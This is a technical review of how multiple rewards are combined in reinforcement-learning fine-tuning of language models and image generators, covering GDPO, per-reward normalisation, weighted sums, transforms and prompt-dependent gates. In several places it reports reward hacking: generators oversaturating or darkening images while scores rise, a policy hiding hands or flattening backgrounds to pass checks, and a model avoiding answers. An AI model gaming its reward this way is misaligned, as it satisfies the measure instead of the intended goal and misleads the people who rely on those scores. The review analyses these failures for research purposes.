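For each update, GDPO computes the advantages as follows:

1. Generate a group of rollouts for each prompt and score every rollout with every reward.
2. Within each group, normalise each reward k separately: Aₖ = (rₖ − meanₖ) / stdₖ.
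3. Multiply the results by the chosen weights and add them: A_sum = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …
4. Across the whole batch, subtract the mean of A_sum and divide by its standard deviation plus a small constant.
5. Use the result as the advantage in the ordinary clipped update.

In step 4, only the division has a real effect, because the sums in each group already average zero. Dividing the whole batch by one number preserves the difference between groups with strong and weak signals. It also stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, training occasionally failed to converge.

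Their first experiment trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, to call external software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked whether the output had the required structure. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 checked the choice of tool and its parameters. The table gives averages over five runs on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
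|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | Raw sum, standard GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | Raw sum, no division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | Untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | Raw sum, standard GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO beat the raw sum on both measures, though by less on the larger model. More surprisingly, the variant without division reached similar accuracy to standard GRPO but never learned the format.

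Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable training, but the reward ranges suggest a more specific explanation. Correctness can vary by 6 points and format by only 1. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation scales their differences in format up to the same spread as rewards in other groups. Without the division, those differences stay small beside the differences in correctness in other groups. If this is right, the small spread in format rewards had to be magnified for the format reward to work.

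The results on mathematics were more mixed. The two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within a length limit. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with the raw sum, but it had scored 29.8% before training. Its answers became much shorter. For the two larger models, the raw sum was slightly more accurate on some benchmarks and GDPO on others. Halving the weight of the length reward changed little under either method.

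These experiments all use language models and rewards from fixed checks. None involves a preference model, so they provide little evidence about how GDPO would balance beauty against faithfulness.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement-learning runs, describes four attempts at per-reward normalisation, apparently with language models. None beat the existing baseline. It attributes two of these failures to dilution of the main correctness signal. With five equally weighted rewards, each normalised to the same spread, correctness supplies only one fifth of the total weight, however much more it matters than the others. But one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against normalisation itself. The proposed remedy is to make the secondary rewards conditional on correctness, an idea that Liu and colleagues also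 tested.

### Tests on image generators

In June, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 1,250 steps with PickScore and the faithfulness checklist, normalising each reward within its group. Their formula follows GDPO up to step 3 but omits the batch step. Faithfulness rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by only 6.8%, so adding the preference reward improved even the quality that the checklist measures.

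This shows that the two rewards can work well together. The comparison has no FLUX.1-dev run with a raw sum of the same rewards, so it can't show whether normalisation is the reason.

Ban and colleagues trained SD3.5-M for 1,000 steps on the same two rewards, each with a weight of 1, and changed only how the rewards were combined. They tried the raw sum, the normalised sum, and a version that normalises every checklist question separately before adding them all up. A Gemini judge then compared the results on a separate set of 1,000 prompts.

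| Comparison | Overall | Faithfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised sum against raw sum | 51.3% to 48.7% | 42.8% to 57.2% |
| Normalised sum against per-question version | 52.8% to 47.2% | 42.8% to 57.2% |
| Raw sum against per-question version | 53.9% to 46.1% | 52.6% to 47.4% |

The normalised sum beat the raw sum overall, but the margin was within sampling error for 1,000 prompts, so normalisation brought at most a small gain in this test. The raw sum clearly won on faithfulness, which normalisation seems to have reduced.

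The faithfulness figures come from the same rough keyword search as the earlier figures, and the search found no usable answer in 30 to 40% of the judgements. With the remaining 600 or more prompts, sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a 14-point gap, but a systematic difference between the judgements with usable answers and those without might. Each method also had only one training run.

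If the result is real, the most likely reason is that the checklist had the larger spread and so dominated the raw sum. *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also builds on Flow-GRPO, divides PickScore by 26 before using it as a reward. If the June runs did the same, one point of PickScore added only 0.04 to the reward, less than one question on an 18-question checklist. Normalisation would then have shifted influence from faithfulness to PickScore, the reverse of the four-image example.

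The per-question version shifts the balance differently. A prompt with 17 questions contributes 17 normalised terms, while PickScore contributes one, so the weight of faithfulness grows with the number of questions. This version beat the normalised sum on faithfulness, as one would expect, but lost to both alternatives overall.

Lyu and colleagues' results fit the same account. They trained SD3.5-M for 4,200 steps to write requested words in requested colours. One reward measured text accuracy, another measured colour, and PickScore measured general quality. Their full method normalises each reward within its group, then divides the sum by the number of rewards. The last row of the table shows the method without that division.

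| Method | Colour | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained SD3.5-M | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Raw sum | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO, sum not divided by 3 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

Summing the raw rewards greatly improved text and colour but barely raised PickScore. Multi-GRPO raised PickScore about three times as much and lost very little text accuracy, so correcting the scale gave a clearly better balance in this comparison.

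Normalisation accounts for only part of this gain. Multi-GRPO also branches each image into several versions during the early denoising steps, to evaluate those steps by the average result of their branches. In an ablation, branching alone improved PickScore only modestly, and adding normalisation raised it further. This ablation is more direct evidence for normalisation than the headline comparison.

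When two combination rules produce advantages of different sizes, some of the difference in results may come from size alone. The last row of the table illustrates this. Dividing every advantage by 3 doesn't change which images the update favours, but it weakens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. Removing the division improved all three scores, and on text and colour the improvement was larger than the full method's gain over the raw sum.

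In *DeFlowCritic* (2026), a raw sum went wrong in the other direction. Adding an aesthetic score to a GenEval reward in a fast version of Flow-GRPO raised the images' aesthetic scores but significantly lowered their compositional accuracy. *DeFlowCritic* didn't test whether normalising the two rewards would prevent this.

Balancing the scales also can't add information that none of the rewards contains. Ban and colleagues trained SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev on a weighted sum of raw scores from four general-purpose reward models, PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with weights chosen to balance their scales. The trained SD3.5-M won only 38.2% of comparisons with its untrained version, and the trained FLUX.1-dev won 51.0%.

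### When the spread is tiny

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group about the same total influence on the policy update, whether its images' scores differ greatly or hardly at all. Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 lead to advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would. If the small differences are just noise in the reward model, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences in quality.

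Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage. In their derivation, the group's standard deviation σ is the same for every image in the group, so 1/σ factors out of the gradient. Halving σ therefore doubles the effect of any given difference in score. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, derives a lower bound on the error of the update that grows as 1/σ², so halving σ quadruples that bound.

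Wang and colleagues blame illusory advantages for the reward hacking they saw on FLUX.1-dev. Training on HPSv2 made the images oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark, while the scores kept rising. Adding a CLIP score to HPSv2 reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Per-reward normalisation makes this risk worse in one respect, because it gives a reward that barely varies as much influence as any other, whereas in a raw sum that reward would have very little. Suppose three images pass 17 of 18 checklist questions and a fourth passes all 18. The fourth image's normalised faithfulness score is 1.73, and the others get −0.58. This bonus is bigger than the one image 1 received for its outstanding preference score in the earlier example, and it depends on one answer from a judge that sometimes accepts missing details.

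The usual safeguard is to add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that answers questions about images, relies on this when a reward is nearly the same across the group. The constant works when rewards are almost perfectly tied, but Flow-GRPO's constant of 0.0001 would make no practical difference in the example with 18 questions, where the standard deviation is 0.024.

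The same paper makes a better point in GDPO's defence, which is that normalising the raw sum can also amplify small differences. Suppose one image scores 1 for preference and 0 for faithfulness, and another scores 0 and 0.99. The two rewards rank the images in opposite order, and the totals are 1.00 and 0.99. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of these totals, so a difference of only 0.01 produces advantages of 1 and −1. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so the two cancel and both images get an advantage of zero.

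Wang and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. A pairwise preference model compares each image with every other image in its group, and the image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. On their own 600-prompt benchmark of prompt following, FLUX.1-dev scored 61.3 before training, 58.8 after training on HPSv2, 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward, and 69.5 after training with this method. The method also produced the best scores on all four measures of image quality.

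This is a large improvement, but a wider spread probably doesn't explain it. If the judge ranks four images consistently, they win none, one third, two thirds and all of their comparisons. After normalisation, these shares become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again, however similar the images are, so near-ties still produce a full-strength training signal. The method may instead make the ranking more reliable, since picking the better of two similar images is easier than scoring each one precisely. The pairwise judge was also a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of comparing pairs from the benefit of a better judge.

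### Statistics from the group or from the batch

The October recipe avoids most of the small-spread problem more simply. Ban and colleagues describe it as GDPO-style normalisation, but they compute each reward's mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, whereas GDPO computes them over the group of images for one prompt. They then add the normalised rewards and compute the advantage by subtracting the group's mean from the total and dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

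Subtracting the group's mean cancels the batch means from the earlier step, except in the recipe's veto, which acts only on preference scores above the batch average. The batch standard deviations remain and are the same for every prompt. The October recipe is therefore close to a raw weighted sum, with weights that the training program recalculates at every update.

Small differences in faithfulness now stay small, so a single wrong answer from the judge has much less influence. If faithfulness has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the batch, passing one more question out of 18 adds about 0.28 after the first normalisation. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would add 2.31 when the other images in the group all tie.

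The drawback is that the rewards are no longer balanced within each group. If the images for one prompt differ a lot in preference and only slightly in faithfulness, preference will again decide their ranking, which normalisation was meant to prevent. A designer may want this, since a small difference in faithfulness may deserve little weight.

Batch statistics also mix differences between images with differences between prompts. Suppose preference scores typically vary by 0.5 within a group, but the groups' averages vary by 2 because the reward model scores some subjects higher than others. The standard deviation over the batch is then about 2.06. If faithfulness scores vary by 0.1 within a group and 0.2 between groups, their standard deviation is about 0.22. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation leaves preference varying by 0.24 within a group and faithfulness by 0.45, so faithfulness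 has nearly twice the influence. Voters never compare images from different prompts, so the variation in preference scores between groups may be largely arbitrary, yet it affects the relative weight of the two rewards.

Nobody has yet measured whether this choice helps image generators. The October paper says that a naive weighted average makes training suboptimal, but its main ablations test the gates, the veto and model merging. They don't compare raw with normalised sums, or group with batch statistics. The June test on SD3.5-M is still the most direct evidence on normalising a preference reward and a checklist, and it showed a near-tie overall and a loss on faithfulness.

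## What fixed weights cannot express

Even when two rewards have the same scale, adding them fixes how much of one makes up for a loss in the other. Some reasonable goals, such as an image that is good enough on both, can't be written as a weighted sum.

### A constant exchange rate

In the sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, one extra point of r₂ is always worth w₂/w₁ points of r₁, whether the image contains everything requested or lacks its main subject. With equal weights, a gain of 1 in preference offsets a loss of 1 in faithfulness, so a large enough gain in preference can offset a missing object.

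For the usual training objective, the effect on the finished generator has an exact formula. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. (This β is the strength of the drift penalty and has nothing to do with the β in DiffusionNFT.) Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting generator makes image x for a given prompt, π(x) the same probability after training, and u the weighted sum of the rewards. Now define

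π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( (w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x)) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the trained policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The ideal policy therefore multiplies each image's starting probability by exp(u/β), up to the common factor Z.

Take three images for the prompt with four giraffes, with both rewards on a common scale, weights of 1 and β = 1.

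| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Sum | Probability multiplied by (before dividing by Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four decent giraffes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Three beautiful giraffes | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Three even more beautiful giraffes | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Training raises the first two images equally, although one of them is lopsided, and it raises the third most of all.

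A larger weight on faithfulness changes the rate at which preference trades against faithfulness, but the rate is still the same for every question. Suppose preference scores for a prompt span 4 points, and the designer wants no preference score to make up for a missing giraffe, which fails one of 18 questions. The faithfulness weight then has to exceed 4 × 18 = 72. At that weight, a slightly wrong shade of blue, which also fails one question, outweighs the whole range of preference scores too.

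The proof of the formula assumes that the policy has reached the optimum. Real runs stop after hundreds of updates, and a LoRA adapter can't represent every distribution. In the June runs on FLUX.1-dev, β was zero, so the optimal policy would generate only the images with the highest reward sum. The exchange rate doesn't depend on these assumptions, because two images in a group with the same reward sum get the same advantage at every update.

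Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, measured how such trade-offs affect image generators. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of winning and losing images without a separate reward model. A single "winner" label works much like a sum of separate scores, since the winning image may be worse than the loser on aesthetics or on its match to the prompt. After training on about 180,000 random pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the original model 66.7% of the time, averaged over six automatic scorers. This win rate was 78.7% after training only on pairs where the label and the separate scores agreed, and 59.0% after training only on pairs where they conflicted.

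Part of that gap results from how the pairs were sorted, because four of the six scorers belong to the same families as the models that sorted them. Conflicting pairs may also have noisier labels. Still, the gap is in the direction that the exchange-rate argument predicts.

### Balanced images that no weights select

Suppose the policy can make three images, with preference and faithfulness scores of A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the Pareto front, since moving from any one of them to another lowers at least one score. With a weight of w on preference and 1 − w on faithfulness, the totals are:

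- A: w
- B: 1 − w
- C: 0.45

Whatever w is, either A or B scores at least 0.5, so C never ranks first. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0 for A and B and about 0.20 for C. Requiring both scores to be at least 0.4 also selects C, because A and B each fail that requirement.

In a plot with one score on each axis, images with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line. Maximising the total means sliding that line outward until it touches the last available point. C lies inside the line from A to B, so the sliding line always passes C before reaching at least one of them. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gave a geometric explanation of the already well-known limitation that weighted sums reach every part of a front only if it bulges outward. It also explained why evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced outcomes even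 on a front that does bulge outward. If C were (0.51, 0.51), for example, it would win only for values of w between 0.49 and 0.51.

A drift penalty weakens this effect but does not reverse it. If the three images start with equal probability, then with w = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the ideal policy generates C 23% of the time, down from 33% before training. No other choice of w or β restores C to 33%. With the product as the reward and the same β, C's share rises to 79%.

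The standard reply is that a generator is random, so it can mix A and B. If it makes each half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both. Mixing fills in the line between A and B, so the front of average scores doesn't curve inward. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches* (2024) states the general theorem that, on a convex problem, every Pareto-optimal point can be reached with some set of weights.

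The reply is correct about averages, but each user receives a single image. Under the mixed policy, half of the users get a beautiful image that doesn't match the prompt, and the other half get a faithful but unattractive one. If a usable image needs at least 0.4 on both scores, the mixed policy never produces one, while a policy that makes only C always does. A benchmark that reports mean preference and mean faithfulness would still rank the mixed policy higher.

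In practice, averages hide whether gains on different rewards occur in the same image. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on an equally weighted sum of four rewards. One of them, ICT, mainly measures how well an image matches the prompt, and another, HP, measures human preference. The trained model's images beat the original's on ICT for 51.1% of prompts and on HP for 52.1%. They won on both for 26.6%, the share expected if the two gains were independent, so training on the sum did not noticeably bring the gains together in the same image.

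None of this shows that the front for a preference reward and a checklist curves inward. Ba and colleagues plotted fronts of ICT and HP for three prompts, with 50 images per method, but didn't test their shape. The A, B and C example proves that a weighted sum can miss a balanced image, but how often this happens in image training is unknown.

### The easier reward comes first

The weights also control training less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues tested this in their GDPO experiments on mathematics, where they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25. The table gives the results on AIME problems.

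| Length weight | Raw sum: accuracy | Raw sum: too long | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Even with the length reward at a quarter of the weight, training almost eliminated long answers. Accuracy under the raw sum rose by 3 points over the sweep, but it stayed below the untrained level under both methods. The training curves of a smaller model in the same paper suggest that this happens because writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. That model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 of 500 steps, and its correctness dropped during that period.

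Normalisation probably also contributes. In a raw sum, if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, the totals differ only in the length reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the length weight. GDPO preserves the weight but gives rare failures very large negative scores. If one answer in 16 is too long, its normalised length score is −3.75. Multiplying by 0.25 still leaves −0.94, about the same as the penalty for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right.

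This result comes from language models, and the problem could be worse with image rewards. The length reward is capped, so the policy can gain little more from it once nearly every answer is short enough. A Bradley–Terry preference score has no upper limit, so if richer texture is easier to learn than correct object placement, the policy can keep increasing its reward through texture for the whole run.

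The evidence from image generators is less direct. Ba and colleagues tried four sets of weights on their four rewards, which included a CLIP score and the preference model HPS. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original, as a share of prompts, according to each reward.

| Weights (ICT : HP : CLIP : HPS) | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 47.4% | 83.0% |
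| 2 : 3 : 2 : 3 | 50.8% | 56.4% | 46.5% | 86.0% |
| 2 : 2 : 3 : 3 | 50.4% | 56.6% | 46.6% | 84.3% |
| 4 : 4 : 1 : 1 | 52.0% | 57.2% | 44.1% | 79.9% |

HPS dominated every time, even with a quarter of the weight of HP. This was probably due to the scale of the scores rather than HP being hard to improve, since training on HP alone brought its win rate to 90.3%. Training on HPS alone raised the average HPS score by 0.014, whereas training on HP alone raised the average HP score by only 0.002, so a fourfold weight was too small to compensate. Ba and colleagues also trained the generator by passing gradients back from the reward models, rather than using GRPO.

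Jang and colleagues train the generator with labels showing which image in each pair won on each of five measures, including aesthetics and a CLIP score for the match to the prompt. They randomly hide some of these labels during training to keep one measure from dominating. Without this step, the aesthetic win rate rose from 91.8% to 96.0%, while the CLIP win rate fell from 57.6% to 49.2%, slightly below parity. They argue that once the easy measure makes the model confident about which image won, the gradient of the loss shrinks for all the measures. That mechanism is specific to DPO-style training, but the outcome is the one to worry about, because the model made easy gains in aesthetics while its images matched the prompts less well.

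The June experiments had no equivalent sweep. Ban and colleagues gave PickScore and the checklist a weight of 1 each in every combined run.

### Rewards that share a bias

Combining several preference models can reduce only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus a bias shared by all the models and an independent error. Averaging four models divides the variance of the independent errors by four but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If the shared bias has a variance of 0.25 and each independent error has a variance of 1, the bias makes up 20% of the error variance in one model and 50% in the average of four.

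If nothing rescales the sum afterwards, adding four scores also adds their shared bias four times, which is equivalent to dividing β by four in the formula for the ideal policy. The drift penalty then holds the policy back less, so the policy moves further in the direction that all four models wrongly reward.

The main test on images used the ensemble of four reward models mentioned earlier. Generators trained on the summed rewards won only 38.2% of comparisons with the untrained SD3.5-M and 51.0% with the untrained FLUX.1-dev. Ban and colleagues conclude that the sum amplified an aesthetic bias common to the four reward models.

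Three of the ensemble's reward models also served as the only reward in separate SD3.5-M runs. Their win rates averaged 39.3%, close to the ensemble's result, and the lowest was 32.8%. On FLUX.1-dev, the ensemble matched HPSv3 alone (50.7%) and did clearly worse than PickScore alone (60.8%). Summing the rewards therefore failed to cancel the models' faults and lost most of PickScore's advantage. But the ensemble did no worse than its worst members, which suggests that summing did not strongly amplify those faults.

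The ensemble seems to have been weakest on faithfulness. In comparisons on SD3.5-M, the policy trained on PickScore and the checklist beat the ensemble 71.7% of the time overall and 80.5% on faithfulness, though the 80.5% figure comes from the rough keyword search described earlier. Human voters also preferred that policy, in 170 of 242 votes.

The policy trained with two rewards did better than the one trained with an ensemble of four, and it won 60.9% of comparisons against the untrained SD3.5-M. Two rewards most plausibly did better than four because a checklist makes different mistakes from a preference model. However, this comparison is confounded, because the two-reward run normalised each reward within its group while the ensemble summed the raw rewards.

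### Flattening a reward once it is good enough

Transforming each reward before adding it can vary the exchange rate, by making further gains count for less when the score is already high. The product used to select image C does this, because maximising a product of positive scores is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. A logarithm flattens as the score rises, so the same gain adds more to the sum when it goes to the lower score.

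Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transform for Bradley–Terry scores:

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference output for the same prompt. The reference output should be good and within the model's reach. When r is well below r_ref, an extra point of r adds almost a full point to u. This rate falls to 0.5 at r_ref and 0.05 at 3 points above it.

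The transform has an exact meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, sigmoid(r − r_ref) is the probability that a voter prefers the output to the reference, which can serve as a definition of "good". Adding the logarithms for two rewards gives the logarithm of P₁·P₂, the probability that the output is good on both, if the two judgements are independent. With this u, the ideal policy becomes

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · (P₁(x)·P₂(x))^(1/β)

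Suppose one image has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, so training on the raw scores raises both images equally. After the transform, with β = 1, training raises the balanced image 1.8 times as much as the other (0.81 against 0.45).

The transform also limits the reward for tiny improvements. When an output's chance of beating the reference rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the raw score multiplies its probability relative to the other output by about 10, while the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01.

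To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to be both helpful and harmless, with a separate reward model for each. They compared a sum of transformed rewards with a weighted sum that used the best of nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum succeeded more often, and its responses had more similar scores on the two properties. It also did better without any training, when it was used only to pick the best of up to 191 responses from the starting model, so its advantage doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

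This is better evidence against fixed weights than a comparison with one arbitrary weight. A later experiment is weaker in this respect. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) doubled the slope of the harmlessness reward below a threshold and made it logarithmic above the threshold, but left the helpfulness reward unchanged. The language model Gemma 2B, trained with this version, beat the same model trained with a plain sum in 75% of decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%.

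The ablation suggests that flattening isn't the main source of the gain. Without flattening, harmlessness got slightly worse and helpfulness slightly better. Without the steeper penalty below the threshold, helpfulness dropped severely because the model often avoided answering. The baseline used untuned, equal weights for the two rewards, so a larger fixed weight on harmlessness might have produced some of the same improvement.

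Both experiments used language models, and moving the transform to images raises several practical problems:

- **The reference has to depend on the prompt.** Votes don't fix the level of a preference score from one prompt to the next, and subtracting the group's mean after a nonlinear transform comes too late to correct this. When Wang and colleagues used a reference of zero for every prompt, results were worse than with the raw reward. For helpfulness, they estimated references from 64 sampled responses per prompt. Doing the same for 10,000 image prompts would take 640,000 images, nearly four times as many as a full October training run.
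- **A checklist score isn't a Bradley–Terry score.** Between 0 and 1, the log-sigmoid curve is almost straight. With a reference of 0.4, it puts C ahead of A and B by only −1.34 to −1.35. Multiplying the centred scores by 10 first widens the gap to −0.95 against −4.02, but the factor of 10 is one more setting to choose.
- **The two judgements overlap.** People who vote on images partly consider faithfulness, so the assumption of independence is doubtful for a preference model and a checklist.
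- **Normalising within the group can undo the flattening.** If four images score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference, their transformed scores differ by less than 0.05. Dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches them back to −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.92, so the policy again gets a full-strength signal to improve images that were already good enough. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as in the October recipe, would preserve much more of the flattening.

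## Gates: when a reward should count

A weighted sum applies the same weights to every prompt, although some criteria suit only some prompts. Ban and colleagues give the example of a request for a country road in an Impressionist style. Few users would object if the image also included a woman or some flowers, but the same additions would be mistakes in a logo that should have no background. No single weight on a reward for leaving out unrequested things suits both prompts, because that reward helps with the logo and does harm with the road.

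A gate decides whether a reward counts. It can depend on the prompt alone, or on how well the image did on another reward.

### The intent gate

The October recipe has a gate that depends on the prompt. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro labels each prompt by how much freedom it leaves.

| Label | What the prompt does | Example | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Closes the specification | "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" | 3,140 |
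| Neutral | Falls in between | Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with the Space Needle, a ferry and Pike Place Market | 4,443 |
| Open | Invites embellishment | "cat in red moccasins" | 2,405 |

Labelling failed for the remaining 12 prompts. The gate g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 for any other, and the combined reward (before a safeguard against known exploits) is

R = z_pref + z_faith + g·z_constr

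where the three z terms are the normalised preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards. Preference and faithfulness always count. The constraint reward counts for 31% of the prompts.

Suppose two images of the Impressionist road are equally faithful. The bare road scores 0.2 for preference and 0.5 for the constraint. The road with a woman and flowers scores 0.9 and −1.0. Without the gate, the totals are 0.7 and −0.1, so training favours the bare road. The gate removes the constraint score, which leaves 0.2 and 0.9, so training favours the richer picture. All the images in a group share a prompt, so the gate is open or shut for the whole group, whatever images the policy generates.

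### How often the gate is wrong

Two of the paper's authors labelled 400 evaluation prompts without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier matched the human label on 77.8% of them. Of the 89 mismatches, 47 were between neutral and open, which the gate treats the same way. The classifier and the human labels agreed on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

| Human label | Gate open | Gate shut |
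|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 22 |
| Neutral or open | 20 | 258 |

The gate opened for 120 prompts, and 20 of those times (17%) it was wrong. It wrongly stayed shut for 22 of the 122 prompts that people considered strict (18%). The 89.5% agreement looks slightly better than it is, because a gate that never opened would have agreed with people 69.5% of the time. If the same error rates hold for the training prompts, the gate is wrongly open for about 520 of them and wrongly shut for about 540.

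Wrongly shutting the gate removes a prompt's constraint reward but leaves the other two, while wrongly opening it makes training discourage additions that the user might have welcomed. The same call to Gemini writes the label and the constraint questions, so a prompt mislabelled as "strict" also gets the general question about unrequested additions. That question does the most damage on prompts that people labelled "open", which made up 8 of the 20 prompts where the gate was wrongly opened.

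### What the gate changed

Ban and colleagues compared the gated run on FLUX.2-dev with one that applied the constraint reward to every prompt. The table also includes their run with only preference and faithfulness rewards. All figures are win rates against the untrained generator.

| Judge | Preference reward | No constraint reward | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Arena reward model | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.642 |
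| Gemini | PickScore | 0.577 | 0.520 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.4 | Arena reward model | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.562 |
| GPT-5.4 | PickScore | 0.537 | 0.499 | 0.611 |

The gated run won more often in all four comparisons. With PickScore, the win rate rose by 0.061 and 0.112, which is too much to be explained by the choice of evaluation prompts. With the Arena reward model, it rose by 0.037 under Gemini and a negligible 0.006 under GPT-5.4. The two 95% intervals under Gemini overlap slightly. Each run used a single random seed. On the 791 public MMRB2 prompts, which were not used for training or choosing checkpoints, the win rate was 0.499 without the gate and 0.563 with it.

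The case for having a constraint reward at all is weaker. The gated run clearly beat the run with no constraint reward in two of the four comparisons and roughly tied in the other two. On the public prompts it led by only 0.563 to 0.556. The October paper reports gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points under Gemini when it discusses this comparison, but those figures match its final model, which averages the weights of two runs. The gated run alone gained 5.3 and 0.4 points. A designer who wants a constraint reward should probably gate it, but leaving it out would have made little difference in half of these tests.

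Ungated training also visibly changed the images, removing harmless scenery along with unwanted decoration. In one example, the background became flat white. An empty background is an easy way to pass a question about unrequested additions, whatever the prompt. Every prompt trains the same adapter, so behavior learned on some prompts can spread to others. This may explain why images for open prompts, which invite embellishment, were also damaged even though the standard checklists contain no constraint questions for those prompts.

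The gate selects suitable prompts, but it also reduces the total constraint reward in training, which might explain some of the gain. The ablation doesn't include an ungated run with a smaller constraint weight to test this. It also lacks a better control, a gate that opens for a random 31% of prompts.

Other image generators vary the reward by prompt in different ways. Xu, Gao and colleagues (*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, 2026) weight rewards differently for each category of prompt, so that portrait fidelity counts for more in portraits and prompt alignment counts for more in typography. They don't test the effect of this weighting separately. In *Mage-Flow* (2026), a tag sends each prompt to only one evaluator, for text rendering, aesthetics or semantic understanding. Different rewards therefore never conflict within a group, but the policy gets no reward for making the image attractive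 when the prompt tests text rendering.

*Mage-Flow* also counts an aesthetic check as passed when it doesn't apply, such as a check of hand anatomy in an image without hands. The policy controls what the image shows, so it can pass this check by hiding the hands.

### Making one reward conditional on another

A gate that depends on the image can also enforce priorities. Liu and colleagues describe a rule that makes an easy reward r_k conditional on a harder one, r_l:

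r_k counts in full if r_l ≥ t, and as 0 otherwise

where t is a threshold. In their mathematics experiments, an answer earned the length reward only if it was both correct and within 4,000 tokens. A short wrong answer then earned nothing. In a group where every answer was wrong, length therefore no longer affected the update.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, with equal weights on both rewards.

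| Length reward | Raw sum: accuracy | Raw sum: too long | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

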